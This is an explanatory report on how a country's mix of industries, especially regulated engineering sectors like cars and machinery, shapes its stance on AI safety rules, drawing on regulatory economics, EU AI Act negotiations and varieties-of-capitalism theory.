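# How national industrial structure shapes a jurisdiction's stance on AI safety rules

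## What counts as industrial structure, and what counts as a strict stance on AI?

Governments approach AI safety very differently. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is a single law that applies across industries. Japan has a much lighter law, and the United States leaves much to its courts. One possible explanation is industrial structure, meaning the mix of industries that produce a country's output, exports and jobs. A country that depends on cars and machine tools might want different AI rules from one that depends on software or banking.

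In April 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany, Europe's largest engineering economy, told an audience at the annual Hannover Messe industrial fair that he wanted to exempt industrial AI where possible from the EU's "regulatory straightjacket", according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2026). His position may seem surprising, because German manufacturers have certified their products for generations and already employ the engineers and testers that strict rules require. They also have their own reasons to want reliable AI, since an injured customer blames the machine's brand.

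### Measuring industrial structure

Economists usually measure an industry's size by its value added, which is the value of what it produces minus the value of the materials and services it buys from others. The World Bank's *Manufacturing, value added (% of GDP)* gives the combined value added of all manufacturers as a share of gross domestic product. In 2024, manufacturing's share was 26.6 percent in South Korea, 24.9 percent in China and 18.0 percent in Germany, according to Factshot's *How large is the manufacturing sector?*, which republishes the World Bank series. Japan's share was 20.6 percent in 2023, and the latest American figure, for 2021, is 10.7 percent.

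Other sources report slightly different shares for manufacturing because they divide by gross value added, which leaves out taxes on products such as VAT and so is smaller than GDP. Destatis' *Industrial sector in Germany remains stronger* (2025), from the German statistics office, puts the German share at 19.7 percent for 2024. On the same basis, JILPT's *Component ratio of GDP by economic activity* (2025), a table from a Japanese labour research institute, gives 27.6 percent for South Korea, 20.7 for Japan and 20.3 for Germany in 2023, and 11.1 for the United States in 2021. The four countries rank in the same order on either measure.

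This ranking is an odd fit for this report, though, because it puts Germany fourth out of five. Manufacturing includes many products that no safety authority checks before sale. Semiconductors were South Korea's largest manufacturing industry in 2024, with 10.1 percent of manufacturing output, followed by steel with 8.7 percent and then oil refining, according to central bank figures in The Korea Times (2026). A memory chip maker may care a lot about AI because AI drives demand for its chips, but it does not have to prove to a safety authority that a product containing AI won't injure people.

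The regulated engineering sectors, mainly cars, aircraft, machinery and medical devices, have to show that their products meet legal safety requirements before selling them. When lawmakers write safety rules for AI inside products, firms in these sectors have to comply, and they already know what complying with a safety law costs. Their share of the economy is therefore a better measure of industrial structure for this report than the share of manufacturing as a whole.

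No statistical office seems to publish that weight as a single number, but a rough estimate is possible. *Production Patterns of Knowledge- and Technology-Intensive Industries* (2026), from the US National Science Foundation's statistics centre (NCSES), gives each country's share of world output in the four industries for 2024. The National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators* (2026) gives the world totals in dollars. Multiplying Germany's shares by those totals puts its output in the four industries at about $313 billion, or 39 percent of its manufacturing output. Applying that percentage to the World Bank's figure for manufacturing's share of GDP puts the four industries at about 7 percent of German GDP. The last column compares the four industries with software publishing and IT services, the part of the economy that sells AI.

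| | Manufacturing, % of GDP | Four engineering sectors, % of manufacturing | Four engineering sectors, % of GDP | Engineering output per dollar of software and IT output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 18.0 | 39 | 7.1 | $2.20 |
| Japan | 20.6 (2023) | 25 | 5.2 | $1.80 |
| South Korea | 26.6 | 17 | 4.4 | $1.20 |
| China | 24.9 | 16 | 3.9 | $3.60 |
| United States | 10.7 (2021) | 20 | 2.1 | $0.40 |

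Germany moves from fourth place to first, and South Korea from first to third. These rankings are approximate because the years do not all match and the international classification counts medical scanners as electronics, which makes the medical figure too low for every country. South Korea and China are too close to rank with confidence. Germany's figure is more than three times that of the United States, and no plausible correction would close that gap.

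A different method gives a similar picture. *The Hamilton Index, 2026* (2026), from ITIF, an American think tank that argues for industrial policy, divides an industry's share of the national economy by its share of the world economy, so 1.0 is the world average. For motor vehicles in 2022, Germany scored 3.54, South Korea 2.33, Japan 2.08, China 1.39 and the United States 0.54. For machinery, Japan led the world with 2.43, just ahead of Germany with 2.21.

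Mexico had the highest score for motor vehicles, at 3.94, which points to a problem with the whole approach. Mexico has no carmakers of its own. Its plants build vehicles for foreign brands, which presumably do most of their lobbying on safety law in Washington, Brussels or Tokyo. Output is a decent guide to a country's political interests only where the firms that design the products and are legally responsible for them are also based there.

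American engineering is also larger than the table might suggest. According to NCSES figures, US firms and plants account for 51 percent of world output in aircraft and spacecraft and 35 percent in medical and dental instruments, and the four industries together produce almost twice as much in the United States as in Germany. They are small only relative to the rest of the American economy, above all software. Their absolute size matters more if industry influences policy through experience with safety rules, which the United States has plenty of, while their relative size, the $0.40 in the last column, matters more if governments listen to whichever industry is biggest.

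### Five kinds of strictness

Strictness on AI has at least five dimensions, and a country can be strict on some and lax on others, though people often rank countries on a single scale from lax to strict.

**Duties before sale on products containing AI.** Some robot arms have a camera and software that stop the arm when a person comes close. Lawmakers can require the manufacturer to test, document and certify such a robot before selling it. Lawyers call these rules before sale "ex ante" rules. Sectoral rules apply to one class of product, as when a machinery law requires manufacturers to ensure that their machines stop safely. Horizontal rules apply to AI in every industry, so the robot's camera software comes under the same law as a program that ranks job applicants. A robot maker can easily fall under both kinds, and then has to work out whether they require the same paperwork.

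Laws of either type tend to state goals and leave out the engineering details. In the EU, technical committees supply these in harmonised standards, which might specify how quickly the robot arm has to stop and how to test it. If a manufacturer follows the standard, the robot is legally presumed to comply. Following the standard is voluntary, but most firms prefer it to devising their own proof of compliance.

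**Duties on developers of general-purpose models.** A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can handle many tasks, and other companies build it into many products. If a carmaker runs its voice assistant on a model from OpenAI, OpenAI is the upstream supplier and the carmaker is the downstream manufacturer. Lawmakers can require the supplier to document the model or test it for dangerous abilities, whatever the carmaker does with it. The AI Act has a separate chapter for such suppliers. A government could coherently want heavy duties on the supplier and light ones on the carmaker.

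**Liability after harm.** Suppose a car's automatic braking system fails to recognise a cyclist, and the injured cyclist sues. Under negligence, the cyclist must show that the carmaker failed to take reasonable care, for instance by skipping tests that competent engineers would have run. Under strict liability, the cyclist needs to show only that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury, so the carmaker is liable even if it took reasonable care.

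The difference between strict and fault-based liability is large in principle but somewhat smaller in court. A court still has to decide what counts as a defect, which is hard for a system that recognises cyclists well on average but misses one in heavy rain. American courts judging a design often ask whether a safer alternative was feasible, which makes the carmaker's choices relevant again. Strict liability still spares the injured person from having to reconstruct what happened inside the company, which may be the hardest part of a case involving machine learning.

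**Who does the checking.** A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets its legal requirements, and either the maker or an outside body can do it. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, the maker of an ordinary packaging machine assesses its own product, but if self-learning software performs a safety function in the machine, the maker has to go to an independent body. Even if the requirements are identical in both cases, the outside assessment costs more, takes longer, and gives someone other than the maker the power to refuse approval.

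**Penalties.** Regulators may be able to fine a company or order a recall, or they may have no enforcement powers. The AI Act, as adopted, allows fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the uses of AI it bans. Another country could copy every duty in the Act without the fines and end up with something much closer to a code of good practice.

The United States is laxer than Germany on checking cars before sale but harsher on liability after a crash. An American carmaker can sell a new model without official approval by certifying that it meets federal safety standards, and the regulator tests samples and pursues recalls afterwards. In Germany, a carmaker needs a public authority's approval before selling a new model. But American juries can award punitive damages on top of compensation, which German courts cannot do. Which country is stricter about cars overall depends on how much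 weight is given to checks and to liability.

The same thing happens within single pieces of legislation. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member governments agreed to weaken some of the AI Act's duties for industry, including those on robot makers, and to postpone others. The same deal added a ban on AI applications for making sexualised deepfakes (Koever, 2026, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*).

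The EU's AI Act applies equally to Germany, where manufacturing makes up 19.7 percent of value added, and Cyprus, where Destatis puts the figure at 4.8 percent. The Act is therefore not evidence of what either country prefers. For EU members, the useful evidence is what governments asked for in the negotiations and what their industry associations lobbied for. For Japan or the United States, the laws themselves are better evidence, though many things besides industry also shape them.

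### Three claims

The claim that engineering economies take a distinctive stance on AI safety has three versions, which people often conflate. A simpler explanation is that companies everywhere want lighter rules for themselves and governments pass the request along. To improve on it, each version has to identify something that engineering economies want and other economies do not.

The strictness claim, the boldest, is that economies dominated by regulated engineering sectors prefer stricter AI rules overall. It would be much less plausible if Germany and Japan favoured looser rules than countries with little engineering on most of the five dimensions. Merz's remark counts against it, but the remark covers only one dimension and concerns a direction of change. A government can ask to loosen the AI Act and still want far more regulation than the US government does, so the fair comparison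 is between the levels of regulation that countries would choose, which are harder to observe than complaints. The claim could also fail if engineering economies were strict on some dimensions and lax on others, with no overall lean.

The form claim is that these economies want sectoral law, with technical standards to fill in the detail, however strict the rules are. Evidence against it would be German or Japanese machine builders campaigning for a horizontal AI law to cover their products, or asking for courts rather than standards to settle the details. The claim would also be weaker if countries without much engineering wanted the same form. There is some sign of this already, since the British government proposed in 2023 to leave AI to existing sector regulators, and manufacturing is only 8 percent of British GDP. Support for technical standards is therefore better evidence for the claim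 than support for sectoral law, because leaving AI to existing regulators is also a convenient way to do very little.

The placement claim is that manufacturers, and the governments that speak for them, want duties and liability to fall on AI suppliers rather than on the makers of products that contain AI. If so, Germany, with about $2.20 of engineering output for every dollar of software and IT services, will push responsibility onto suppliers, while the United States, home to the largest suppliers, will resist. It would be evidence against the claim if manufacturers asked for relief for model developers as well as for themselves, or accepted responsibility for the whole product without trying to pass any of it back. The prediction is also weaker where one firm both develops the AI and makes the product. For a carmaker that trains its own driving software, rules that shift the burden to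 suppliers would only move it from one department to another.

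## Why might a manufacturer want strict AI rules, and why might it resist them?

Although companies often complain about regulation, George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually seek it out and shape it to their own benefit. The state can force people to do things, which no company can, and Stigler described four ways an industry can use that power: it can ask for subsidies, barriers against new competitors, fixed prices, or rules that hold back substitutes for its product and favour complements to it.

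Subsidies are less attractive to an industry than barriers to entry, because subsidies draw in new firms that claim a share. Rules on substitutes can also protect an industry while seeming to serve another purpose. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which protected both the roads and the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed trucks a payload of 14,000 pounds if they served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with trains. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, roads were better, and rail hauls were longer, since trucks competed weakly over long distances.

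A manufacturer could want AI rules because they keep competitors out. It could also want them because AI software is a complement to its machines, and a law might make that software safer or better documented at someone else's expense.

### Costs that weigh more on rivals

A company that has built industrial robots for decades already employs people who write risk analyses and deal with inspectors. The money it spent on building that department is a sunk cost, meaning the company can't recover it. A start-up with one robot has to build the department before it earns anything. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) reports this complaint from Julia Hoxha, who runs the medical AI company Zana Technologies and said a start-up in her field needs a regulatory officer from the first day. The study rests on 15 interviews and a workshop, with support from the German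 AI Association, so it is a better guide to the reasons firms give than to how many firms share them. DIGITALEUROPE (2023), a digital industry lobby, cited European Commission data under which a firm of 50 people could pay well over €300,000 to put one AI product on the market.

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from a rule that it also has to pay for. Their market has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small rivals that follow it. If a product standard makes each extra unit dearer for the rivals to produce, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more or sell more. The rivals don't have to go bankrupt, and the dominant firm doesn't have to lose money first, as it would in a price war. But its own costs usually rise too, so the price it can get for its existing output has to go up by more than its average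 cost. In their model this happens when

c / r < 1 / (1 + d / ((1 − s) × f))

Here c is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, r is the rise in its rivals' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), and s is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticities d and f are the percentages by which buyers cut their purchases and rivals expand their output, respectively, when the price rises by one percent. Suppose the firm has half the market, d is 1 and f is 2. The right-hand side is then one half, so the firm gains if the rule raises its average cost by less than half as much as it raises its rivals' marginal cost. If buyers cut their purchases sharply when the price rises, d is large and the right-hand side falls towards zero.

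This theory fits AI rules that raise the cost of each machine, such as a requirement to put a certified sensor on every one, better than rules that impose a fixed cost. An outside assessment of the design costs about the same whether the firm sells ten machines or ten thousand, so it doesn't change the cost of making one more. In the basic model, it affects the price only if some rivals leave. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory of raising rivals' costs concentrated on variable costs.

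The advantage also depends on who the rivals are. A German machine builder competes largely with established firms in Italy or Japan, which also have compliance departments, so a new rule may cost all of them about the same. Politicians also tend to favor small firms. Under the American oil import quotas that Stigler studied, the smallest refiners got a quota of 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. The AI Act similarly sets lower maximum fines for small companies, which reduces the advantage a large firm might hope for.

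### Making suppliers answer for their AI

A forklift maker that buys an image-recognition model usually can't see how the supplier trained it, but an injured warehouse worker will probably still sue the forklift maker. The maker could ask for guarantees in the contract, but suppliers' standard terms tend to protect the supplier instead. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the terms for AI coding tools. Anthropic caps its total liability at the greater of what the customer paid and $100, and the coding platform Replit requires users to cover its losses from their use of the product. OpenAI protects business customers against some claims over its models' output, unless they switched off the safety features. A large carmaker can presumably negotiate better terms. A machine builder with 200 employees may not be able to, and it has the most to gain from a legal duty on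 the supplier.

The AI Act already contains such duties for high-risk systems, which include the safety components of many regulated products. Under Article 25(4), a firm that supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's maker on what information, technical access and other help it will provide (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*). Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Developers of general-purpose models must also document them, because downstream firms need to understand a model to build it into their products and to meet their own legal duties (European Commission, *Recital 101*). A downstream firm that thinks a developer has broken these rules can complain to the Commission, which opened a page for such complaints in July (European Commission,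 2026, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*).

There is a respectable economic case for making model suppliers liable for flaws in their models. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on Steven Shavell's work on accident law for its rule that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, and that if several parties can reduce it, none should escape liability entirely. A supplier can fix a flaw in its model once for all its customers. The rule is less convenient for manufacturers in another respect, because they would still be liable for how they build the model into their products.

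*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a formal model to show why a manufacturer should worry about rules that cover only its own product. In the model, a supplier brings a system up to some level of safety, and a specialist, here the machine maker, can then raise it further. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two firms share the revenue, and each firm's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes. With the paper's simplest numbers, where both cost factors and the revenue per unit of safety are 1, and an equal split of the revenue, each firm contributes 0.25 without regulation. The product then reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

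Suppose the regulator requires a level of 0.49 from the maker alone. The product already exceeds that level, but the supplier can now contribute nothing, because the maker has to reach 0.49 by itself or give up the product. The supplier's profit rises to 0.245, the maker's falls to about 0.005, and the product is slightly less safe than before. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the supplier and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each firm earns 0.25. The two firms couldn't reach this outcome by private agreement in the model, because once the supplier has invested, the maker does better by stopping short of what it promised. A legal requirement removes that option, which is why Laufer and colleagues suggest that firms may have reason to ask for one.

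This argument supports rules on both firms better than rules on the supplier alone. It also depends on customers paying more for safety. If buyers can't tell a safe machine from a slightly less safe one, neither revenue nor profits will rise. Many suppliers also sell components at a fixed price instead of sharing revenue, which changes their incentives.

Placing duties on model developers also has practical limits. A developer doesn't know what every customer will do with its model, which the forklift maker Jungheinrich described to Hacker and colleagues as a chicken-and-egg problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that, for AI systems that act on their own, developers are best placed to stop a model from reproducing sensitive data, but some risks arise only once another firm has connected the model to particular tools in a particular setting. BMW raised the case of fine-tuning,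 where a manufacturer trains a bought model further on its own data. Past a certain threshold, the manufacturer takes over the developer's duties, including some that only the original developer has the information to fulfil.

A manufacturer that gets very strict upstream rules could also lose suppliers. Schnurr warns that they may stop offering their products for high-risk uses if they find the duty to share information vague or excessive, or fear for their trade secrets.

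### Certificates and the firms that issue them

A hospital in Portugal can't inspect the software in a German surgical robot, so it relies on a certificate that the robot meets EU requirements. The certificate brings the manufacturer customers who would otherwise hesitate, some of them from competitors without one. The manufacturer also has only one set of requirements to meet for the whole EU market. The software company SAP told Hacker and colleagues that complying with one AI law is easier than complying with 27.

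Outside the EU, the certificate is worth most if other countries recognise it or adopt similar rules. EU policymakers hope companies will apply EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several, as happened when Apple moved its chargers to USB-C. In *AI regulation* (2025), which treats the subject as a game between states and companies, Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold doubt that this will happen with AI. Meta and Apple have delayed AI products in Europe instead of changing them everywhere. Worldwide adoption may be more likely for machinery, since exporters have long built to European standards, but American and Chinese buyers have no obvious reason to pay extra for an EU assessment of a robot's software.

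Certification could even hurt manufacturers if it makes their products easier to compare. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models one AI developer and two competing firms that adapt its model for their own products. In this setup, policies that increase competition on quality always help consumers. They also raise the developer's profits and cut those of the two firms, which compete partly by paying the developer for more training. A published score for how reliably each robot detects a person might have this effect, but a simple pass mark that every product carries probably wouldn't.

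Testing companies earn income from mandatory outside checks, and most of it comes from manufacturers. Countries with a lot of engineering also tend to have large testing companies, so industrial structure can produce a lobby for strict checks alongside the firms that have to undergo them. Germany's TÜV Association, which represents the big testing companies, therefore has a reason to disagree with the machine builders about these checks. The testing companies' case is weaker when they can't keep up with demand. Hoxha said that in the medical field, the notified bodies, which governments authorise to assess products under EU law, are overworked and too few.

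### What the maker loses

The most common complaint in Hacker and colleagues' interviews is duplication. An engineering company described "double documentation obligations with different approaches but similar content". BMW asked whether a brake assistant gets any safer if the AI Act applies on top of the existing approval process for cars. The online bank N26 made the same complaint, putting the overlap between the AI Act's conformity assessment and German banking rules at about 90 percent. Duplication affects regulated industries in general, so by itself it can't explain why an engineering economy would take a different position from, say, a financial centre.

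Delay costs money too. Each new legal review pushes back a launch, and a firm may have to wait to update its software if the change requires a new assessment. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the German medical software firm Tiplu, said her managers feared further delays for a device that was already going through the demanding EU approval for medical products. Some of the firms interviewed avoid high-risk uses of AI. This can reduce safety as well as improve it, since the features they drop might include one that stops a machine before it injures someone.

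Manufacturers may also resist strict rules for fear of falling behind foreign rivals. The German AI Association, KIBV (2026), warned that the United States and China are investing massively and that the next generation of AI companies may emerge outside Europe. This argument is about AI developers and applies only partly to machine builders, because a Chinese robot maker must also meet EU rules to sell in the EU. A German robot maker is at a disadvantage mainly in other markets, if it has to bear the cost of European paperwork there or if its engineers learn to use AI more slowly than their competitors.

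### One manufacturer, two answers

In this illustrative example, a company sells 2,000 machines a year, each with an AI safety component. In its first year of use, each machine has a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing an accident that costs the company €5 million. That is an average of one accident every ten years, or an expected loss of €0.5 million a year.

Suppose a new law requires the supplier of the AI component to test and document it. The accident rate halves, which cuts the company's expected loss to €0.25 million. The company can also now recover 60 percent of that from the supplier, which leaves €0.1 million. (The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves partway in this direction by extending strict liability to makers of defective components and software, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.) Suppose a different law requires a second assessment of the company's own machine.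 This costs €0.3 million a year and prevents only 5 percent of accidents, because the existing assessment already catches most faults.

| | Expected accident loss | Cost of compliance | Gain or loss for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new law | €0.5 million | – | – |
| Duty on the AI supplier | €0.1 million | – | €0.4 million gain |
| Second assessment of the machine | €0.475 million | €0.3 million | €0.275 million loss |

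The company should support the first law and oppose the second. Once the first is in force, the second looks even worse, because 5 percent of the remaining €100,000 is only €5,000.

The company gains €200 per machine from the supplier's duty, unless the supplier raises its price to offset some or all of that. A supplier that expects to pay €75 per machine for the company's claims will probably add that amount to its price. The company would then keep €125 per machine from having fewer accidents, minus whatever the supplier charges for the extra testing.

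The second assessment loses money on the assumption that it mostly repeats the first. A first outside assessment that prevented 60 percent of accidents would pay for itself. If the second prevents only 5 percent, the expected accident loss would have to be €6 million a year, twelve times the amount assumed here, for the company to break even.

The company might still want the second assessment if it drove a competitor out of the market. If each machine earns €5,000 before accident costs, or about €4,760 after them, the company has to sell 58 more machines a year to recover €275,000, an increase of 2.9 percent. If each machine earned only €2,000 before those costs, it would have to sell about 156 more, an increase of nearly 8 percent.

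A sales gain of 2.9 percent can be hard to achieve because the assessment drives out only small competitors. A rival that earns the same per machine and pays the same €0.3 million would lose money only if it sold fewer than 63 machines a year. The company would therefore have to win nearly all the customers of the largest rival that the law could push out. If ten rivals with 50 machines each gave up, it would need only 12 percent of their customers, so the strategy can work in a market with many tiny producers. Rivals also have rent and salaries to pay, so some larger ones might leave too. The company could also break even with no extra sales if prices rose by €137.50 per machine.

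A manufacturer can therefore rationally want strict rules for its AI supplier and fewer for itself, as the placement claim predicts. The same reasoning would also apply to a bank or hospital that buys AI. Manufacturers differ mainly in that their accidents injure people and that they already go through an assessment, so they gain more from a duty on the supplier and less from another check on their own products.

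### From a company's interest to a government's position

Stigler thought that an industry has to offer a political party votes and resources, such as campaign money or help with fundraising, to get the policy it wants. Governments therefore don't decide policy by adding up companies' gains and losses. An industry can often succeed against the interests of most voters, because a rule that costs each household a few euros isn't worth their time to fight, while the companies that gain millions from it will work hard to get it.

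Each company would rather let others pay for lobbying, since it benefits either way. This free-rider problem is smaller when the firms are few or close together. Stigler compared when American states began licensing barbers, lawyers, dentists and other occupations. States where a larger share of an occupation worked in large cities licensed it earlier, while the size of the occupation made no clear difference once he pooled the data. He acknowledged that the results were not robust, but they are still a reason to be careful about ranking countries by engineering's share of GDP, since the location of factories may matter as much as their output.

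German manufacturers have easy access to government. Carmakers and machine builders are concentrated in a few federal states, including Baden-Württemberg, home to Bosch and Mercedes-Benz, and Lower Saxony, which owns a fifth of Volkswagen's voting shares. The premiers of these states have strong reasons to take the industry's side in Berlin. Trade associations deal with the free-rider problem by charging members fees, and they combine hundreds of separate complaints into a position paper that the economy ministry can use in Brussels.

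A trade association has to take positions that all its members can accept. Duplicate paperwork annoys every member, so it is an ideal target for a campaign. A plan to raise small rivals' costs would split the association, because those rivals are often members. Published positions will therefore tend to understate any interest in keeping competitors out, and its absence from them is only weak evidence that manufacturers lack that motive.

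Organised opponents can also stop an industry from getting the rules it wants. Veterinarians, unlike barbers, serve a well-defined group of customers, livestock farmers, and Stigler found that states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed vets later. Manufacturers who want obligations placed on AI suppliers face opponents who are few, rich and easy to organise. Other ministries have their own constituencies, such as consumers for a justice ministry or unions for a labour ministry.

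Governments do not always take the position that their manufacturers' interests would suggest. During the final negotiations on the AI Act in 2023, the governments of Germany, France and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models (roughly what the Act calls general-purpose models) should regulate themselves. These three large manufacturing economies might have been expected to want binding rules on those developers, since their manufacturers would benefit from having the obligations placed there. *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, objected that the largest developers would pass the burden of compliance to their customers. It called for outside assessment of those developers and lighter rules for smaller ones. DIGITALEUROPE opposed heavy rules for foundation models,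 so business was also divided.

One explanation is that governments also care about industries they don't have yet. Lancieri and colleagues cite the French model developer Mistral as partly succeeding in pushing EU regulation towards its own interests. Mistral employed very few people in 2023 compared with the car industry, so France evidently valued it for what it might become.

Lancieri and colleagues describe a game in which a government first decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, the government chooses how hard to enforce, and companies may finally leave the market. Governments also compete with each other to attract AI companies. Strict regulation risks arbitrage, in which companies move to a laxer country. But if every country writes its own rules, companies face fragmentation and have to make different versions for different markets. Lancieri and colleagues support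 the framework with historical examples from fields such as privacy and competition law, so it is a way of organising the evidence more than a test of a theory. It deals mostly with AI developers and hardly mentions manufacturers.

An AI developer can keep a new model out of Europe without losing much revenue, but a German machine builder can't easily leave Germany. It can threaten to build its next factory elsewhere, but that threat is slower to carry out and less believable. The government therefore has to worry that strict rules on model developers will deprive its own manufacturers of the best models, and it may go easy on foreign developers partly for that reason. Rules that differ between markets hurt machine exporters more than most companies, because they may need a separate design and certificate for each market. This gives them good reason to support common international standards,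 even where they would have preferred looser rules.

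## What does the varieties of capitalism theory predict?

By Stigler's reasoning, a German machine builder and an American one should want much the same things from a law, such as fewer competitors and a supplier who pays for accidents. They may still want different kinds of law, because they find workers, money and technology in different ways. *An Introduction to Varieties of Capitalism* (Hall and Soskice, 2001) builds a theory around those differences, sorting rich economies by how companies cooperate with the people they depend on. It hardly discusses product safety, so predictions about AI rules have to extend its reasoning to a case it doesn't cover.

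### How companies cooperate

A company depends on many people it can't simply command, and Hall and Soskice divide the resulting coordination problems into five areas. The company has to agree on wages with its workers and their unions. It has to find people with the right skills, who want to know that training will be worthwhile. Its investors want some assurance about their money. It may have to share technology and agree on standards with its suppliers and customers, although each could misuse what it learns about the others. Finally, its employees know things about its products that managers don't, and can keep that knowledge to themselves.

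In liberal market economies, companies handle these problems mainly through competition, formal contracts and orders from management. In coordinated market economies, they rely more on long-term relationships, and on associations that pass on information and put pressure on members who cheat. For example, when a German machine builder spends three years training an apprentice, industry-wide wage agreements make it hard for a competitor to lure her away with higher pay, and employers' associations press large firms to train their share. American firms lack this protection, so they tend to leave basic training to schools and colleges, which teach skills that any employer can use.

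These arrangements also support each other. Hall and Soskice call two institutions complementary if the presence of one raises the returns from the other. German investors can learn about a company from its suppliers and its industry association, so they don't have to judge it by quarterly profits. The company can then keep its skilled workers through a recession, and workers who expect to stay have a reason to learn skills that are useful only there. Stock market reform could therefore harm apprenticeships, and companies in such a system may defend rules that outsiders see as a burden.

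Hall and Soskice classify the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Ireland as liberal economies. They classify Germany, Japan, Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands, Belgium and four Nordic countries as coordinated. France, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Greece and Turkey fit neither type well.

Japanese companies coordinate differently from German ones. German companies cooperate mainly within an industry, so two rival machine builders may train apprentices to the same curriculum and sit on the same standards committee. Japanese companies cooperate within a *keiretsu*, a group of companies from different industries that usually centres on one large manufacturer. They share technology and train staff within the group, and compete hard with rivals in their own industry.

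### The claim about innovation

Hall and Soskice argue that coordinated economies are better at incremental innovation, meaning steady small improvements to existing products. They argue that liberal economies are better at radical innovation, meaning new kinds of product or major changes in production. A skilled machinist with a secure job can suggest an improvement that changes the job without fear of losing it. An American company can hire fifty specialists for a risky project and let them go if it fails.

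Their evidence was European patents from 1983–84 and 1993–94, divided into 30 fields. They scored each country in each field by subtracting the field's share of the world's patents from its share of the country's patents. Germany and the United States had almost opposite patterns. Germany scored high in machine tools, engines and transport, and the United States in biotechnology, semiconductors and telecommunications.

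Medical engineering was also an American strength, and Hall and Soskice treat it as a field of radical innovation. So not all regulated engineering sectors fall on the coordinated side of their divide.

Charts for two countries are weak evidence for a claim about sixteen. Taylor (2004), in *Empirical Evidence Against Varieties of Capitalism's Theory of Technological Innovation*, tested the claim across the industrialised democracies and found that the data did not support it. The earlier evidence depended heavily on including the United States. The United States differs from Ireland or New Zealand in many ways besides its labour market, including size and spending on military research, so its lead in new technology may have little to do with liberal institutions.

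Counting patents by field also assumes that every biotechnology patent is radical and every engine patent incremental. Citations allow a finer test because they show how later patents build on each invention. Akkermans, Castaldi and Los (2007), in *Do 'liberal market economies' really innovate more radically than 'coordinated market economies'?*, used citations and concluded that the hypothesis failed across manufacturing. In the published version, which adds more measures of radicalness, Akkermans and colleagues (2009) still reject the hypothesis as a general rule but find that it holds for a substantial number of industries and for one important dimension of radicalness.

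*Disentangling patterns of economic, technological and innovative specialization of Western economies* (Meelen, Herrmann and Faber, 2017) cites an estimate that 5.75 percent of biotechnology patents were radical, against 2.76 percent of patents in engines and engine parts. The biotechnology share is about twice as high, but nearly all the patents in both fields were incremental. In the paper's own test, a country's type of economy accounted for the fields it patents in, predicted its exports only weakly, and hardly explained how radical its inventions were. The link to exports may be weak because large companies often design a product in one country and build it in another.

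The weak result on exports suggests that the type of economy may not determine what a country makes. If so, a coordinated economy need not be an engineering economy, and the theory's explanation of AI policy is distinct from the industrial structure argument.

### Standards and contracts

Two chapters in the same volume come closest to discussing product rules. Jay Tate's chapter compares how countries set technical standards and stresses how much collective standard-setting affects companies' behaviour. In Germany, industry associations promote common standards, which spread new technology and make it easier for engineers from different firms to work together. Few American industries have associations that can get companies to agree on standards, according to Hall and Soskice. Companies there often compete to make their own technology the standard, and the winner licenses it to the others.

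This description fits American computing better than American engineering. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers has published a boiler code since 1915, and American committees also write standards for cars and industrial robots. An American robot maker's preferences on AI safety rules may therefore be closer to a German one's than the theory suggests.

Steven Casper's chapter compares contract law in Germany and the United States. Two firms developing a product together can't foresee everything that might go wrong. German courts allow them to use unusually open-ended clauses, provided the clauses rest on the industry association's prevailing standards. For instance, a contract might require a supplier to keep its braking sensors up to date, and a court could use the association's standard to decide what that means. American courts keep more strictly to the written text, so they give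 little help to firms that want a looser, long-term arrangement. A German standard can therefore determine some of what a supplier owes a manufacturer, and a manufacturer with a seat on the standards committee has some say in those obligations.

### From institutions to AI rules

Hall and Soskice expect governments to support new international rules only when the rules don't threaten the institutions their companies rely on most. Orfeo Fioretos, another contributor to the volume, applied this idea to the negotiations before the EU's Maastricht Treaty. He traced Britain's opt-out from the social charter to its efforts to protect its liberal market institutions.

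The same reasoning applies to a German robot maker. It relies on standards committees, where it sits with competitors and customers, and on engineers who know the standards well. An AI law that left the engineering details to harmonised standards would make more use of both. A law that had a new agency approve each system by its own criteria, or that left the question to the courts, would bypass the committees. The German government should therefore prefer the law that uses committees, as the form claim predicts.

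Another reason to expect this is that a regulator needs to know where a company's AI fails, and the company may fear that the government will use the information against it. Stewart Wood's work on labour market policy, which Hall and Soskice draw on, suggests that companies would rather trust an association that answers to its members. An association could collect test results from many robot makers and turn them into a standard without revealing any one company's failures. This arrangement also depends on a government that can't easily break it. Wood argued that British industrial schemes failed because business was reluctant to trust governments with so much power.

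Japanese manufacturers should have less use for detailed law. A carmaker can probably get test records from a sensor supplier in its own *keiretsu* without a statute. Japan's light AI law fits this prediction but also other explanations. American companies should prefer contracts, competition between technologies and little interference from agencies, with courts settling disputes.

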